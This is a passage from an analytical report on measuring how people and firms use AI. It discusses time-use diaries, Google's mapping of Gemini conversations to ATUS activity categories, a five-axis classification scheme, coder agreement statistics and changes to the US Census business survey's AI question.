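Marking each activity in which a respondent used AI overstates the time spent using it. If someone uses a chatbot for two minutes during 40 minutes of cooking, all 40 minutes count. The total is therefore the time spent on activities that involved AI, which is an upper limit on the time spent using AI. Asking "for about how many minutes?" after each yes would fix most of this, but it would lengthen an already long interview. ATUS limited the length of its well-being questions by choosing three activities at random from each diary and asking how the respondent had felt during each. If it did the same for AI with 7,500 respondents, and people had used AI in 5% of activities, it would find about 1,100 AI-assisted activities. That is enough to estimate a national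 total, but leaves few in each group once analysts divide them among 17 categories.

Phones could instead record how long people use AI systems. *Tracking time in a digital world*, from ESCoE, a British research centre for economic statistics, lists screen time among the new kinds of data that online diaries could collect, but warns that the results must stay representative and comparable with earlier surveys. For example, a screen-time log could show two minutes in a chatbot app at 6.15 p.m., and the diary would show that the phone's owner was cooking at the time.

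The episode mark with a follow-up on minutes is the best of the three methods for producing national figures. It preserves the old time series and ties each use to a purpose. A separate code is worth adding only for sessions where talking to the AI is the main activity.

### The first attempt

No national time-use survey appears to have published results on AI from any of these methods. The first to do so will probably be the American Time Use Survey (ATUS). In July 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) invited comments on a proposed set of AI questions for it. The District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026) reproduces the bureau's argument that federal surveys collect some information on technology, but none links AI use to a detailed record of what people did. The bureau wants to find out whether people have used AI tools, for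 which tasks, how this differs between demographic and occupational groups, and how it relates to time spent on work, education, household production and leisure. It plans to ask the questions for two years from January 2027. The bureau still needed clearance from the White House budget office when FedScoop reported the plan in *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026).

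The value of the data will depend on whether the questions refer to particular episodes in the diary. ATUS modules normally come at the end of the interview and take no more than five minutes. If interviewers ask only whether the respondent used AI yesterday and for what, analysts can compare the days of users and non-users, but the two groups also differ in age, schooling and job, so it would be hard to tell what the AI changed. If the questions refer to specific episodes, analysts can see which activities people used AI for and how long those activities took.

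### Gemini conversations in ATUS categories

Meanwhile, the most detailed picture of AI in daily life comes from a company that sorted its users' conversations into the diary's categories. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, drew a sample of 14.7 million interactions with Google's AI products between 6 and 19 April 2026. For their analysis of home life they used about 10 million of these, from the Gemini app and from AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search engine. Software separated work from everything else, grouped similar conversations and matched each group to an ATUS activity. Worldwide, the shares were:

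| ATUS category | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Socializing, relaxing and leisure | 26.4% |
| Education | 20.7% |
| Work | 13.5% |
| Household activities | 11% |
| Personal care | 9% |
| Consumer purchases | 5.2% |
| Professional and personal care services | 4.8% |
| Travelling | 2.7% |
| All other categories | 6.7% |

More than 86% of the conversations were therefore unrelated to paid work. The sample leaves out paid access through Google's programming interface and the AI in its office software, so work probably makes up a larger share of people's use of Google's AI than it does in the sample.

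Iscenko and colleagues also found conversations in 74% of all ATUS categories, and those categories account for about 98% of the time Americans spend awake. A category counts as covered if it contains a single group of conversations from at least ten users, which is a low threshold in a sample of 10 million conversations. The 98% figure therefore does not mean that AI helps with 98% of the waking day.

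For the United States, where diaries exist to compare with, the economists set the conversations against the clock. They left out work and sleep and calculated, for each category:

ratio = (category's share of conversations) ÷ (category's share of time)

A ratio of 1 means that a category takes up the same share of Americans' AI use as of their remaining waking time. Leisure and household activities are close to 1. Consumer purchases reach nearly 3, education 5.8, and professional and personal care services, which include banks, lawyers and doctors, more than 7. Government services and civic obligations reach almost 20. Eating and drinking take up a share of conversations about 18 times smaller than their share of people's time. Travel, sport and care of household members are also below 1.

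The detailed codes show which activities produce the large ratios. In education, homework and research for class are heavily over-represented while attending class is under-represented, which makes sense, since a student can ask Gemini about an essay but still has to sit through the lecture. Health questions that people deal with themselves, comparison shopping and vehicle repair also have large ratios. When Iscenko and colleagues ranked detailed activities by percentage points instead of by ratio, no government service made the top ten. People spend so little of an average day dealing with the government that even a small share of conversations produces a very large ratio.

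The timing of the sample also makes the government figure doubtful. The largest group of government conversations concerned licences and the payment of taxes, fines and fees, and the two-week sample includes 15 April, the deadline for federal tax returns. The diaries cover the whole of 2024. A sample from two weeks in August might give a much lower ratio for government, and for education as well, since most students are on holiday then.

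### A share of conversations is not a share of time

The ratio equals the number of conversations per hour of an activity, divided by the number of conversations per hour of all activities in the comparison. It measures how often people turn to AI relative to the time they spend on the activity, regardless of how long the conversations last. If someone has five one-minute conversations with a chatbot about a parking fine and then practises Spanish with it for 40 minutes, the fine accounts for 83% of the six conversations and 11% of the conversation time.

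The two halves of the ratio are also classified differently, since software codes a conversation by its subject and ATUS coders classify what the person was doing. A question about visa rules typed during a film is a government service in Google's data and television in the diary. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that looking something up is not the same as doing it. They present the time shares as a control for how much attention people already give an activity, not as a claim that AI replaces it.

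Unlike ATUS respondents, the users in Google's logs do not represent the US population. If students are a larger share of Google's users than of Americans, education will look over-represented even if each student uses AI no more than anyone else does.

Analysts also cannot treat the conversation shares as a rough stand-in for time. Differences in time spent explain nearly half of the variation in conversation shares across the broadest ATUS categories, but only around 20% across the most detailed ones.

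The share of conversations in a given period is easier to interpret alongside the number of hours people are awake in it. Iscenko and colleagues report that around half of conversations about medical, legal, financial and government matters take place outside office hours, and suggest that AI in effect keeps those offices open around the clock. But a nine-to-five week covers only 40 of the 112 hours that someone who sleeps eight hours a night is awake. If half of the conversations fall within those 40 hours, people ask about these matters nearly twice as often per waking hour while the offices are open as while they are closed. Evening and weekend access is convenient, but the timing is not evidence that people turn to AI mainly because the offices are closed.

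### Household production

Most of the conversations in Google's sample concern life outside paid work, and some of them support unpaid work that GDP leaves out. Economists identify such work with a test that Margaret Reid proposed in 1934. An activity is productive if the household could pay somebody else to do it, which is true of cooking and cleaning but not of watching a film.

In a comment printed with the Google study, Diane Coyle, a Cambridge economist who advised its authors, argues that unpaid work deserves the same attention as paid work. Statistical agencies collect far less data on it, although by some estimates it is worth a large fraction of GDP. Technology also moves tasks across the production boundary, which can make measured productivity misleading. If a woman stops paying an accountant and does her tax return with a chatbot, the accountant's fee disappears from GDP even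 though the return still gets done. Coyle expects that demand for services such as therapy and tax preparation might fall in this way.

Earlier household technology had the opposite effect. Washing machines and refrigerators freed women to take paid jobs, which helped raise measured productivity growth in the 1970s and 1980s. Coyle thinks more work could move between paid jobs and households now, because more people are paid to do what households could do themselves. Eight such services, including childcare, home health care and food services, accounted for about 11% of US non-farm jobs in 1990 and 15.7% in 2025.

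She adds that AI can make household work faster or better. Diaries are good at detecting time savings but miss nearly all improvements in quality. If a father uses a chatbot to plan healthier meals in the same half hour as before, his diary still shows half an hour.

### What the saved time might be worth

Iscenko and colleagues try to estimate the dollar value of the time AI saves on household work. Respondents to the American Time Use Survey (ATUS) spent an average of 17.8 hours a week in 2024 on cooking, shopping, housework, childcare, gardening, odd jobs and maintenance. The economists value each hour at $12.02, a conservative wage that the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses for the cost of hiring someone to do the work. They assume that AI saves between 0.5% and 5% of the time.

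At 0.5%, an average adult saves a little over five minutes a week, which is worth $56 a year per person and $14.9 billion across all US adults. A saving of 2% is worth just under $60 billion, and a saving of 5% about $149 billion. The study's summary gives a figure of about $100 billion for savings of 30 minutes a week. With the same wage and population, 30 minutes is worth about $84 billion, so the summary's figure seems to be generously rounded or based on slightly different inputs.

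The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on the percentage, which is an assumption. Iscenko and colleagues say there is no definitive evidence of how much time AI saves at home. They mention one estimate of 43% to 64%, but it covers things that households do in a web browser, such as shopping, so they sensibly don't apply it to cooking and cleaning.

Even the economists' upper figure would require large time savings. Their analysis of the conversations found that AI mostly helps with planning household work, but most of the 17.8 hours goes on physical chores. If planning took up a tenth of that time, AI would have to halve planning time to save 5% of the total. The average includes adults who never use a chatbot, about half of all adults according to the Pew Research Center, so users would have to save twice as much. The upper figure also doesn't subtract the time people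 spend writing prompts, checking answers or following bad advice.

Other choices push the estimate down. The $12.02 hourly wage isn't adjusted for the last five years of inflation, and help with a legal problem is worth more than that. The estimate also leaves out the value of better decisions about health or schooling. The gains may be uneven, because men spend as much as 30% less time than women on these tasks, so women have more time to save. This matters less if women use AI less than men do.

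Diaries could eventually replace the assumed percentage with a measured one, if the saving is large enough. A saving of 0.5% is about 46 seconds a day, and ATUS, with fewer than 10,000 respondents a year, is far too small to detect it. A saving of 5% is nearly eight minutes a day, and a difference of that size between AI users and otherwise similar non-users might well show up in the data from 2027.

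## A classification of AI use by sector, purpose and activity

A time-use diary can tie a use of AI to an episode of cooking or paid work, but a statistician still needs categories for that use. Much of the classification already exists, since ISIC covers industries and the time-use classifications cover purposes. No official classification covers what people ask AI to do or how much of the work they hand over, so a statistical office would have to write those parts itself.

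A classification of AI use would first need a defined unit. A workable unit is one *use*, meaning a request to an AI together with the follow-up messages about the same matter. Survey respondents can describe a use, diarists can record one, and software can usually identify one in a usage log, so the same codes can be applied to all three sources.

### Five short lists

The simplest design is a single list with entries such as "emails at work", "homework", "recipes" and "coding". Respondents recognise the entries easily, but many uses fit two of them. A list that kept every combination of industry, occupation, activity and delegation apart would need 22 × 10 × 10 × 4 = 8,800 entries for paid work alone. Five separate lists, or axes, need 54 labels in all:

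| Axis | Candidate top-level categories | Existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | The 22 ISIC sections, such as manufacturing, education and health | ISIC Revision 5 |
| Occupation | 10 major groups, such as managers, professionals and clerical support workers | ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations |
| Purpose | Paid work; learning; running a household; care of family members; volunteering; social and community life; leisure; health and self-care | ICATUS 2016 |
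| Activity | Finding information; explaining; advising; writing and editing text; summarising and translating; writing code; making images, sound or video; analysing data; processing records and transactions; conversation for its own sake | A taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, much adapted |
| Delegation | Information only; part of the work; the whole result; unattended work | No official standard |

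Each axis also needs a residual category and a code for "not known".

Separate axes make missing information easier to handle. If a log shows what someone asked but not their job, the record can still get an activity code, whereas a single list would force the whole record into "unknown". Separate axes are also easier to revise. When AI agents became common, an office with five axes could have added a category for unattended work without changing its figures by industry.

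Crossing the axes shows patterns that no single axis can. For example, *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) crosses work relevance with the user's intent, the topic and the work activity. A conversation that looks like work may turn out to be study or a practical errand.

Classifying AI use by sector, purpose and activity at once leaves few survey respondents in each cell. If a survey of 5,000 people finds 2,500 AI users, and all of them have jobs, each of the 22 sectors contains about 114 users on average. Dividing those among ten activities leaves about 11 in each cell, too few to publish. A statistical office would have to publish results for sector, purpose and activity separately, and combine only two at a time, using broad categories.

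### What goes on each axis

Coders should fill in *sector* and *occupation* only when the use serves an organisation or a job. If a person has two jobs, they should record the one that the use serves. ISCO is a better source for the occupation axis than O*NET, because O*NET ties its tasks to occupations and so doesn't separate a worker's occupation from their activity.

*Purpose* follows the divisions of ICATUS, with two merged. ICATUS separates growing food for the household from cooking it, but few AI users in rich countries grow much of their own food, so one category for running a household is enough. A country with many subsistence farmers should keep the two separate.

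Software cannot easily separate paid work from other use. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) uses a language model to decide whether conversations are "occupationally relevant". In a sample answer included in the model's instructions, a question about the risk factors for a medical condition counts as relevant because health professionals might need to know them. Patients ask the same question, and they far outnumber health professionals. The test may suit a study of what AI could do for each occupation, but it would badly overstate paid work in a national figure.

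*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) uses a more careful method. A classifier first reads all of one user's conversations and writes a short profile, including signs of the person's occupation or education. It then uses the profile to sort each conversation. For example, a tax question from someone who asks about clients' accounts every day is probably for work. This method needs much more personal information than classifying one conversation at a time, and it still infers the purpose, which survey respondents can report directly.

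The *activity* must be identifiable from the request. "Explaining" and "finding information" sometimes overlap, so a request for a fact counts as finding information and a request to understand something counts as explaining.

*Delegation* is the least settled axis. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) uses data from the AI company Anthropic that sort conversations into five patterns. It groups validation, task iteration and learning as augmentation, in which the AI supports a person's work, and directive use and feedback loops as automation. It then gives each O*NET task the label with the larger share of conversations. For calculating the cost of orders and sending out invoices, 68% of conversations were directive, and the other 32% have no pattern in the data. Adapting lyrics for composers and singers also counts as automation, with 58% of conversations labelled automation and 40%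 augmentation. A statistical office should publish the shares, since a single label leaves out the smaller one.

What the user does with the AI's answer also matters. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment, compared the AI's text with what participants submitted and coded each submission as full copy-paste, partial copy-paste, paraphrase or no direct use. This was possible because the researchers had both texts. An AI company normally doesn't see what the user does with its text, so coders working from logs have to go by what the user requested. They would code a request for a complete letter as "the whole result" even if the user then rewrote every line, so logs will tend to overstate delegation. Survey designers could borrow the experiment's four codes and ask respondents whether they used the AI's text as it stood, changed it, took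 ideas from it or ignored it.

### Domains or activities

Survey designers have argued mostly about two of these axes. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, runs an expert group on household surveys of technology use, which set up a subgroup on AI in 2025 with members from statistical offices, international organisations and universities. ITU's *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) describes their disagreement over whether to ask people about *domains* of use, such as education, work or health care, or *activities*, such as generating an image or translating a text.

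Activities are concrete, so respondents recognise them more easily, but a list of them goes out of date as the technology changes. Domains stay the same for years and match the way governments divide up policy. However, people may not connect a tool with a domain unless the question gives examples, such as using AI to look for a job.

The EU's 2023 household survey on technology supports the worry about outdated lists. *Measuring how people use AI* (Attwenger, 2024) gives the survey's timetable. Officials assessed data needs and drafted questions in 2021, approved the final questionnaire in February 2022 and published the results in December 2023. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, after the legal acts for the survey had come out. Any list of AI activities in the questionnaire would have been two years old on publication and would have omitted ChatGPT, which had created the demand for the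 figures.

The subgroup left the choice open and asked countries to carry out cognitive testing first, in which a small number of people talk through how they understood a question and arrived at an answer. The tests should find out what respondents take "AI" to mean, whether they recognise their own experience in the options, whether anything is missing, and how all this varies between groups. The subgroup also suggested an open question in early rounds to catch unlisted uses. It recommended five priorities for new indicators: use, awareness, frequency, domain and activity.

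The full expert group, with 272 participants from 79 countries, accepted the recommendations in September 2025. According to ITU (2025), members also worried about adding questions to already long questionnaires. They extended the mandate of the subgroup, which published its new report, ITU's *EGH subgroup on measuring the use of AI through household surveys* (2026), in August 2026.

Domain and activity describe different things, so a scheme with several axes can include both, but questionnaire space is limited. EU law limits the number of mandatory survey variables to 5% more than in November 2019, as the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) explains, and officials rotate topics from year to year to stay under the limit. A survey could reasonably ask about purpose every year and about activities every second or third year, with examples of current activities printed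 beside each purpose. Updating the examples need not break the series, but it can change the answers, so its effect would need testing. Austria and Brazil have already asked about both purposes and activities.

Surveys elsewhere tend to record either the activity people use AI for or the context in which they use it, but not both. The U.S. Census Bureau asks workers about a list of job tasks, and found that 34% of those aged 18 to 49 used AI to write communications, documentation or instructions, compared with 29% of older workers. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1864* (2026), interviewers across the EU will ask users of generative AI in 2027 whether they used it for private purposes, work or formal education. They will also record each person's occupation, but recording industry is optional. The European data on AI will not show whether people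 were drafting, translating or coding.

The subgroup's categories need revising before anyone tests them. Its examples of domains include work and productivity, health care and creative activities. A nurse who has an AI write a leaflet for patients could tick all three, because the list mixes purposes with sectors and activities. Its examples of activities include chatbots and voice assistants, which are tools rather than activities.

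### NIST's sixteen activities

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published a more systematic list of activities. Theofanos, Choong and Jensen (2024), in *AI Use Taxonomy*, define 16 "human-AI activities" by how the AI system contributes to what a person is trying to achieve:

- content creation, content synthesis, information retrieval and digital assistance
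- detection, monitoring, image analysis, prediction and discovery
- decision making, recommendation and personalisation
- process automation, performance improvement, robotic automation and vehicular automation

The grouping here is only for readability. Content synthesis, for example, means combining or summarising material into a coherent whole, and monitoring means watching something over time to learn how it behaves.

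The taxonomy deliberately omits the field and the technique. Detecting a fraudulent payment and detecting a tumour count as the same activity, whatever kind of model is used. An activity axis needs this property because the sector and purpose axes already record the field.

The list has serious gaps when used to count people's AI use. Theofanos and her co-authors started from common uses in industry and checked the list against the AI projects of NIST and other federal agencies. It therefore covers organisations' uses well, with examples such as wildfire monitoring and drug discovery, but has no category for explaining an idea to someone or chatting for company. Both would probably be counted as "digital assistance", defined as a personal agent that answers questions and carries out requests in conversation, a definition that fits nearly everything people do with a chatbot.

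The activities also overlap. Theofanos and colleagues point out that decision making often includes prediction, and that digital assistance may include recommendation. They treat a task as a combination of activities and let analysts study either the primary activity or the whole combination. This suits their aim of helping people evaluate AI systems, since a tester may want to measure performance on each function separately. But statisticians need totals that add up, so the scheme here uses the primary activity, the one that produces what the user asked for. It also drops "performance improvement", because almost any use of AI is meant to improve performance.

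### A bookkeeper's day

Suppose a self-employed bookkeeper asks a chatbot when a client's tax return is due. Later she asks it for a recipe, then for help with her daughter's fractions homework. Before going to bed she sets an AI agent to reconcile a month of invoices against bank payments. The codes would be:

| Use | Sector | Occupation | Purpose | Activity | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
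| Tax deadline | N, professional services | 33, business and administration associate professionals | Paid work | Finding information | Information only |
| Recipe | Blank | Blank | Running a household | Finding information | Information only |
| Homework | Blank | Blank | Care of family members | Explaining | Information only |
| Invoices | N, professional services | 33, business and administration associate professionals | Paid work | Processing records and transactions | Unattended |

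AI use is coded to the sector of the organisation the user works for. If a bookkeeper with her own business asks about a bakery client's tax deadline, the answer helps the bakery, but the use belongs to section N, and more precisely to ISIC class 6920, which covers bookkeeping. If the bakery employed her, the same question would count under manufacturing. The difference is a little odd, but ISIC classifies bookkeeping itself in the same way.

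The recipe and the tax question have the same activity and delegation codes and differ only in purpose. The purpose code depends on the user's reason for asking, whatever the topic.

**The homework** is harder to classify. It counts as care, because the mother is looking after her child and ICATUS treats a parent's help with schoolwork as care. Someone coding from the text would see a fractions exercise and probably choose education. The instructions in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* lead to the same result, because they assign questions that might appear in a school assignment to the school category. Purpose should be coded for the person using the AI, so if the daughter typed the question herself, it would be learning, even on her mother's account. An education ministry will want both cases in one total, so care of family members should have a subcategory for help with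 schoolwork that analysts can add to learning.

An agent that processes invoices overnight gets the highest delegation code because it works through many steps unsupervised. Coders assign each use the highest level it reaches, even if the user checks the result in the morning. An eight-hour run counts as one use. In a time-use survey, it adds only the minutes the user spends setting it up and checking it. An office that wants to track machine time should record it as a separate variable.

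Two of her four uses are paid work. In the 2027 EU survey she would tick the boxes for work and private purposes, and might also tick formal education for the homework. The boxes are separate, so adding them up would count the boxes she ticked without showing how her use is divided between purposes.

### Cases that strain the scheme

#### Several purposes in one conversation

The bookkeeper may well type her first three requests into one long chat. Researchers have dealt with such mixtures in at least three ways. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* assigns the conversation to the domain with the strongest evidence. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a language model sorted conversations between students and ChatGPT into augmentation, automation, mixed and other, and classified 18% as mixed. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's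 workplace assistant Copilot, divides each conversation equally among the work activities it matches, so if it matches three, each receives a third.

Assigning each conversation to its strongest domain produces a bias that more data cannot remove. If each of 100 users has a conversation with two work requests and one household question, this rule reports 100% work, although only 67% of the requests are for work. A "mixed" category avoids the error but leaves nearly a fifth of the data without a specific domain. Splitting each conversation's count among its domains is fairer, although it gives a one-line question as much weight as an hour of drafting.

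The best rule is to divide the conversation into uses first and code each one. The student experiment shows that this is feasible, since the model also classified all 435 prompts individually, putting 49% under explaining concepts and 12.6% under editing. The count then has to be split only when one request serves two purposes, as when a teacher writes a quiz for both her class and her son.

#### AI hidden in other software

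The bookkeeper's accounting program may use machine learning to suggest a category for each bank payment without her knowing. ITU's subgroup recommended that household surveys cover only *conscious* use, in which respondents know they are using AI.

The scheme can count a use when someone makes a request to an AI or knowingly accepts something it produced. If a worker clicks a button marked "explain this difference with AI", that counts. The automatic categories do not, unless the worker knows about them. The figures therefore depend partly on labelling. When a software company puts an AI badge on a feature it has offered for years, reported use will rise although nobody works differently. ITU's *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage*, a set of slides about the European surveys, also mentions the worry that many products now claim to include AI and it is hard to tell what counts.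 Embedded AI is better measured in a separate series, by asking software suppliers.

#### Agents that call other agents

The overnight agent might have a second agent match payments and a third write to suppliers about missing invoices. An AI company that counts requests could record hundreds for this work, but in this classification everything set off by one human instruction counts as a single use. The other agents are assigned the same sector, occupation and purpose. Activity describes the result the person wanted, so the letters to suppliers are classified as part of processing records.

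Inheritance applies only within an organisation. If a supplier's own agent answers queries about invoices, it works on the supplier's instruction, so its replies count as the supplier's use and take the supplier's sector. Where an agent runs every night on a standing instruction, each run is one use, and coders should mark it as scheduled. If only the original instruction were counted, a firm that set up a nightly job in January would appear to have stopped using AI by December.

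#### Firms that sell an AI service

Suppose a start-up sells letting agencies a chatbot that answers tenants' questions, built on a large AI company's model. Selling AI does not count as using it, so the start-up is a user only when it uses AI for its own work, such as writing code, and that use belongs in ISIC section K. The letting agency uses the chatbot to serve customers, which falls under section M, real estate. The tenant who asks it about a broken boiler is using it to run a household.

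The same exchange can therefore appear in both business and household statistics, much as a purchase in a shop is both the shop's turnover and a family's spending. Adding the two together would count the exchange twice. The AI company's direct customer is the start-up, so the AI company's logs may show all the tenants' questions as coming from a programming firm. If the AI company does not know who the end users are, the sector should be "not known".

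### Whether two coders agree

A rule is only useful if different people apply it the same way. To find out, an office has two coders classify the same uses without consulting each other. The share of identical codes is easy to understand but flattering, because coders who guessed would sometimes agree too. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

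A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 uses is paid work:

| | Coder B: paid work | Coder B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: paid work | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Coder A: other | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Two raters each label the same 100 uses as "paid work" or "other", and they agree on 80. Each labels 30% of uses "paid work", so by chance both would choose "paid work" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of uses and "other" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, giving 58% agreement. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

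Both coders nevertheless report the same total, 30% paid work, because their disagreements cancel out. A national share can be accurate despite mediocre coding if there are as many errors in one direction as in the other. Errors affect comparisons between groups more, because when coders often confuse paid work with other uses, the difference between, say, older and younger users looks smaller than it is.

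Kappa also measures only consistency. Two coders who both put every medical question under paid work would score 1 and both be wrong. This is a danger when both coders are runs of the same language model. The test therefore needs human coders, and some of the uses should come from volunteers who can say what they were doing.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified a large sample of real messages by software and checked the categories with human coders. A critical review on the Thoughtful Technologist site, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, reports that the human coders reached a kappa of 0.46 on topic and 0.13 on the quality of the interaction. By a common rule of thumb, 0.46 is moderate agreement and 0.13 is barely better than chance. The review also objects, fairly, that the check used only 149 conversations. With the proportions in the example above, a sample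 of that size would leave a margin of about 0.15 either way around a kappa of 0.52. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 1,400 conversations.

The same review describes a case that adding more people to label the data would not resolve. Someone may learn the programming language Python for a new career or for enjoyment, and a yes-or-no label for work cannot record the difference. This classification counts both as learning unless an employer is paying for the time.

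### How much detail

Coders disagree more as categories get finer. Suppose two coders sort 100 uses into drafting text, editing text and everything else. Each finds 30 cases of drafting and 30 of editing, and their only disagreements are over 20 uses that one calls drafting and the other calls editing. Kappa is 0.70. If the office merges drafting and editing, the disagreement disappears and kappa rises to 1.

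The activity axis has one category for writing and editing, although having an AI write a letter from scratch differs from having it correct one. The two are merged because most of the difference can be recorded on another axis, as whether the user hands over all of the work or only part of it.

The available lists of activities vary widely in length. NIST's has 16, while O*NET has 332 "intermediate work activities", the level that the Copilot study uses. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) groups the roughly 20,000 work activities in the O*NET database under the headings Think, Do and Interact. Long lists help in studying which tasks AI could perform, but they are hard to use for a national figure, because a survey respondent cannot choose among 332 options and a coder reading one short message will often have too little information to choose.

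A hierarchy lets the office keep some detail without claiming more precision than the data allow. Coders assign the most detailed code that the information supports. Each year, two people independently code a new random sample of around 1,400 uses, and the office calculates kappa, a measure of their agreement, at every level. It publishes the detailed categories where kappa is above, say, 0.6, and elsewhere publishes only the broader category they belong to. The office keeps the detailed codes on file so that it can release them for earlier years if better rules or questions later raise agreement.

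## What national surveys ask about AI now

Statistical offices in the United States and Europe have mostly added a few AI questions to existing surveys of business conditions or internet use. None of these surveys covers all five axes of sector, occupation, purpose, activity and delegation. The surveys of firms cover sector well, the European survey of individuals covers purpose, and hardly any cover delegation.

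### The US survey of firms

The main American source is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the Census Bureau runs every two weeks and which is the source of the figure of 18% of firms. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the bureau draws about 1.2 million businesses from its register of employers each year and splits them into six panels. Each panel gets the questionnaire once every 12 weeks, so about 200,000 businesses receive it in any two-week round. Answering is voluntary, and Allen counts about 20,000 responses a round at the end of 2025, enough to keep the chance error in a national share of 18% to roughly half a percentage point either way.

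Two of the 24 questions are about AI. One asks whether the business used it in the last two weeks, and the other whether it expects to in the next six months. Respondents can also answer that they do not know, and Allen reports that 10% to 11% did so in late 2025. The bureau keeps these firms in the total when it calculates percentages. If they used AI as often as the firms that gave a definite answer, a published rate of 18% would mean that about 20% of firms used AI.

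The sample leaves out farms, railways, the Postal Service, religious organisations and public administration. The industry figures also leave out businesses with establishments in more than one sector, such as a manufacturer with its own shops, which the U.S. Census Bureau counts only in the national total. These businesses are disproportionately large, and large companies use AI most, so the published sector rates are probably too low. The exclusion avoids the miscoding that would result from giving each of these businesses a single industry code.

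In the latest figures, for the two weeks ending 1 November 2026, 25.0% of U.S. firms used AI, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's table of the Census figures. The rate in health care and social assistance was 25.3%, though nursing and residential care facilities used AI about half as often as doctors' offices and other ambulatory care. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives rates for other sectors in early May 2026, when the national rate was 19.8%. The rate was 39.7% in information (which includes software and publishing), 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail.

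The core questions cover only one of the five axes, sector, and cover it well. The responses show that a third of finance and insurance firms used AI in a given fortnight, but not whether they used it to detect fraud or to write routine messages to clients.

### The change of wording in November 2025

From September 2023, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. On 17 November 2025, it replaced that phrase with "in any of its business functions". Both versions gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples of AI.

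For example, a plumbing company that uses a chatbot to write its advertisements would correctly answer no under the old wording, because the advertisements are not the service it sells, and yes under the new wording.

The narrow wording was deliberate. Allen explains that its designers wanted a conservative measure of significant use, which the U.S. Census Bureau contrasts with using AI for simple tasks like drafting emails. By 2025 the narrow wording left out much of what firms were doing. In its *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025), which sought clearance for a longer set of AI questions introduced at the same time as the broader wording, the bureau explained that the revision was meant to capture how businesses use AI, including generative AI, across many functions beyond production. The revision also responded to data users' interest in how employees adopt AI and for which tasks.

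Reported AI use nearly doubled when the survey's wording changed. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) puts it at 3.7% in September 2023, about 10% in late 2025 and about 18% after the change. In Kent Applied's table, the first result under the new wording is 17.3%, for the two weeks to 16 November 2025. The old series had risen by 3.9 points in the year to September. At that pace, use would have risen by about 0.6 points in the eight weeks between the last old result and the first new one. The actual jump was more than seven points. Even if adoption had tripled its pace, the wording would still account for most of the jump.

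The exact effect of the new wording cannot be recovered, because the bureau appears to have switched every firm at once. If it had given each version to half of the firms in one round, about 10,000 responses per version would have measured the effect to within about one percentage point. A federal shutdown also stopped collection from 1 October to 13 November, so the survey missed three rounds just before the change.

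The change also altered the differences between industries, so no single correction factor can make the old and new figures comparable. Among the five large industries Allen compares, the reported rate of AI use rose by 10.6 points (47%) in professional services and by 7.5 points (159%) in manufacturing. This implies increases from about 23% to 33% in professional services and from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing. Professional firms were nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI under the old question, and less than three times as likely under the new one. A law firm that drafts contracts with AI is using it to produce its service, so it could already answer yes to the old question, but a machine maker that uses AI only to write product descriptions could not.

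Firm size also mattered. Willison shows the rate for the largest firms, those with 250 or more employees, at around 12% in September 2025 and around 30% in February 2026. A large company has separate departments for marketing, personnel and IT, and it can now answer yes if any one of them uses AI. In the summer of 2025, the old series appeared to fall for these firms, and an investment company published a chart with a headline about adoption trending down. Under the new question, their rate rose by about ten points between February and October 2026. The earlier dip may have been mostly noise, but a question limited to production was a poor basis for a headline about AI adoption in general.

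The bureau changed the wording again from 19 October 2026. To comply with Executive Order 14434, the question now refers to "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". It also gives examples of uses, such as forecasting, pricing and quality control, where the 2025 version named techniques. Before the first results appeared, Willison asked whether the new wording would affect the answers. So far it apparently has had little effect. In Kent Applied's table, the national rate was 24.6% in the last round before the change, 24.2% in the first round after it and 25.0% in the next. Differences of that size are within or close to ordinary chance variation. By contrast, widening the part of the business that the question covers nearly doubled the result.

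### Business functions and workers' tasks

The longer set of questions is the AI supplement, which the Census Bureau attached to the BTOS between 17 November 2025 and 8 February 2026, two years after its first AI supplement. All six panels received the new one, and the bureau pooled about 117,000 responses, roughly 10% of the firms it contacted. It estimated that answering would take 20 minutes and tested the questions in two rounds of interviews beforehand.

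The first supplement had a single list that mixed applications with technologies. The U.S. Census Bureau replaced it with two lists, one of AI techniques such as machine learning and one of business functions such as marketing, to make the concepts clearer and the answers better.

The supplement lists 15 business functions, which range from marketing and customer service to finance and research. It also asks what workers do with generative AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports the leading answers:

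| Business functions, as a share of firms using AI | | Workers' tasks, as a share of firms whose workers use generative AI | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and marketing | 52% | Writing or editing | 85% |
| Strategy and business development | 45% | Searching for information or technical help | 50% |
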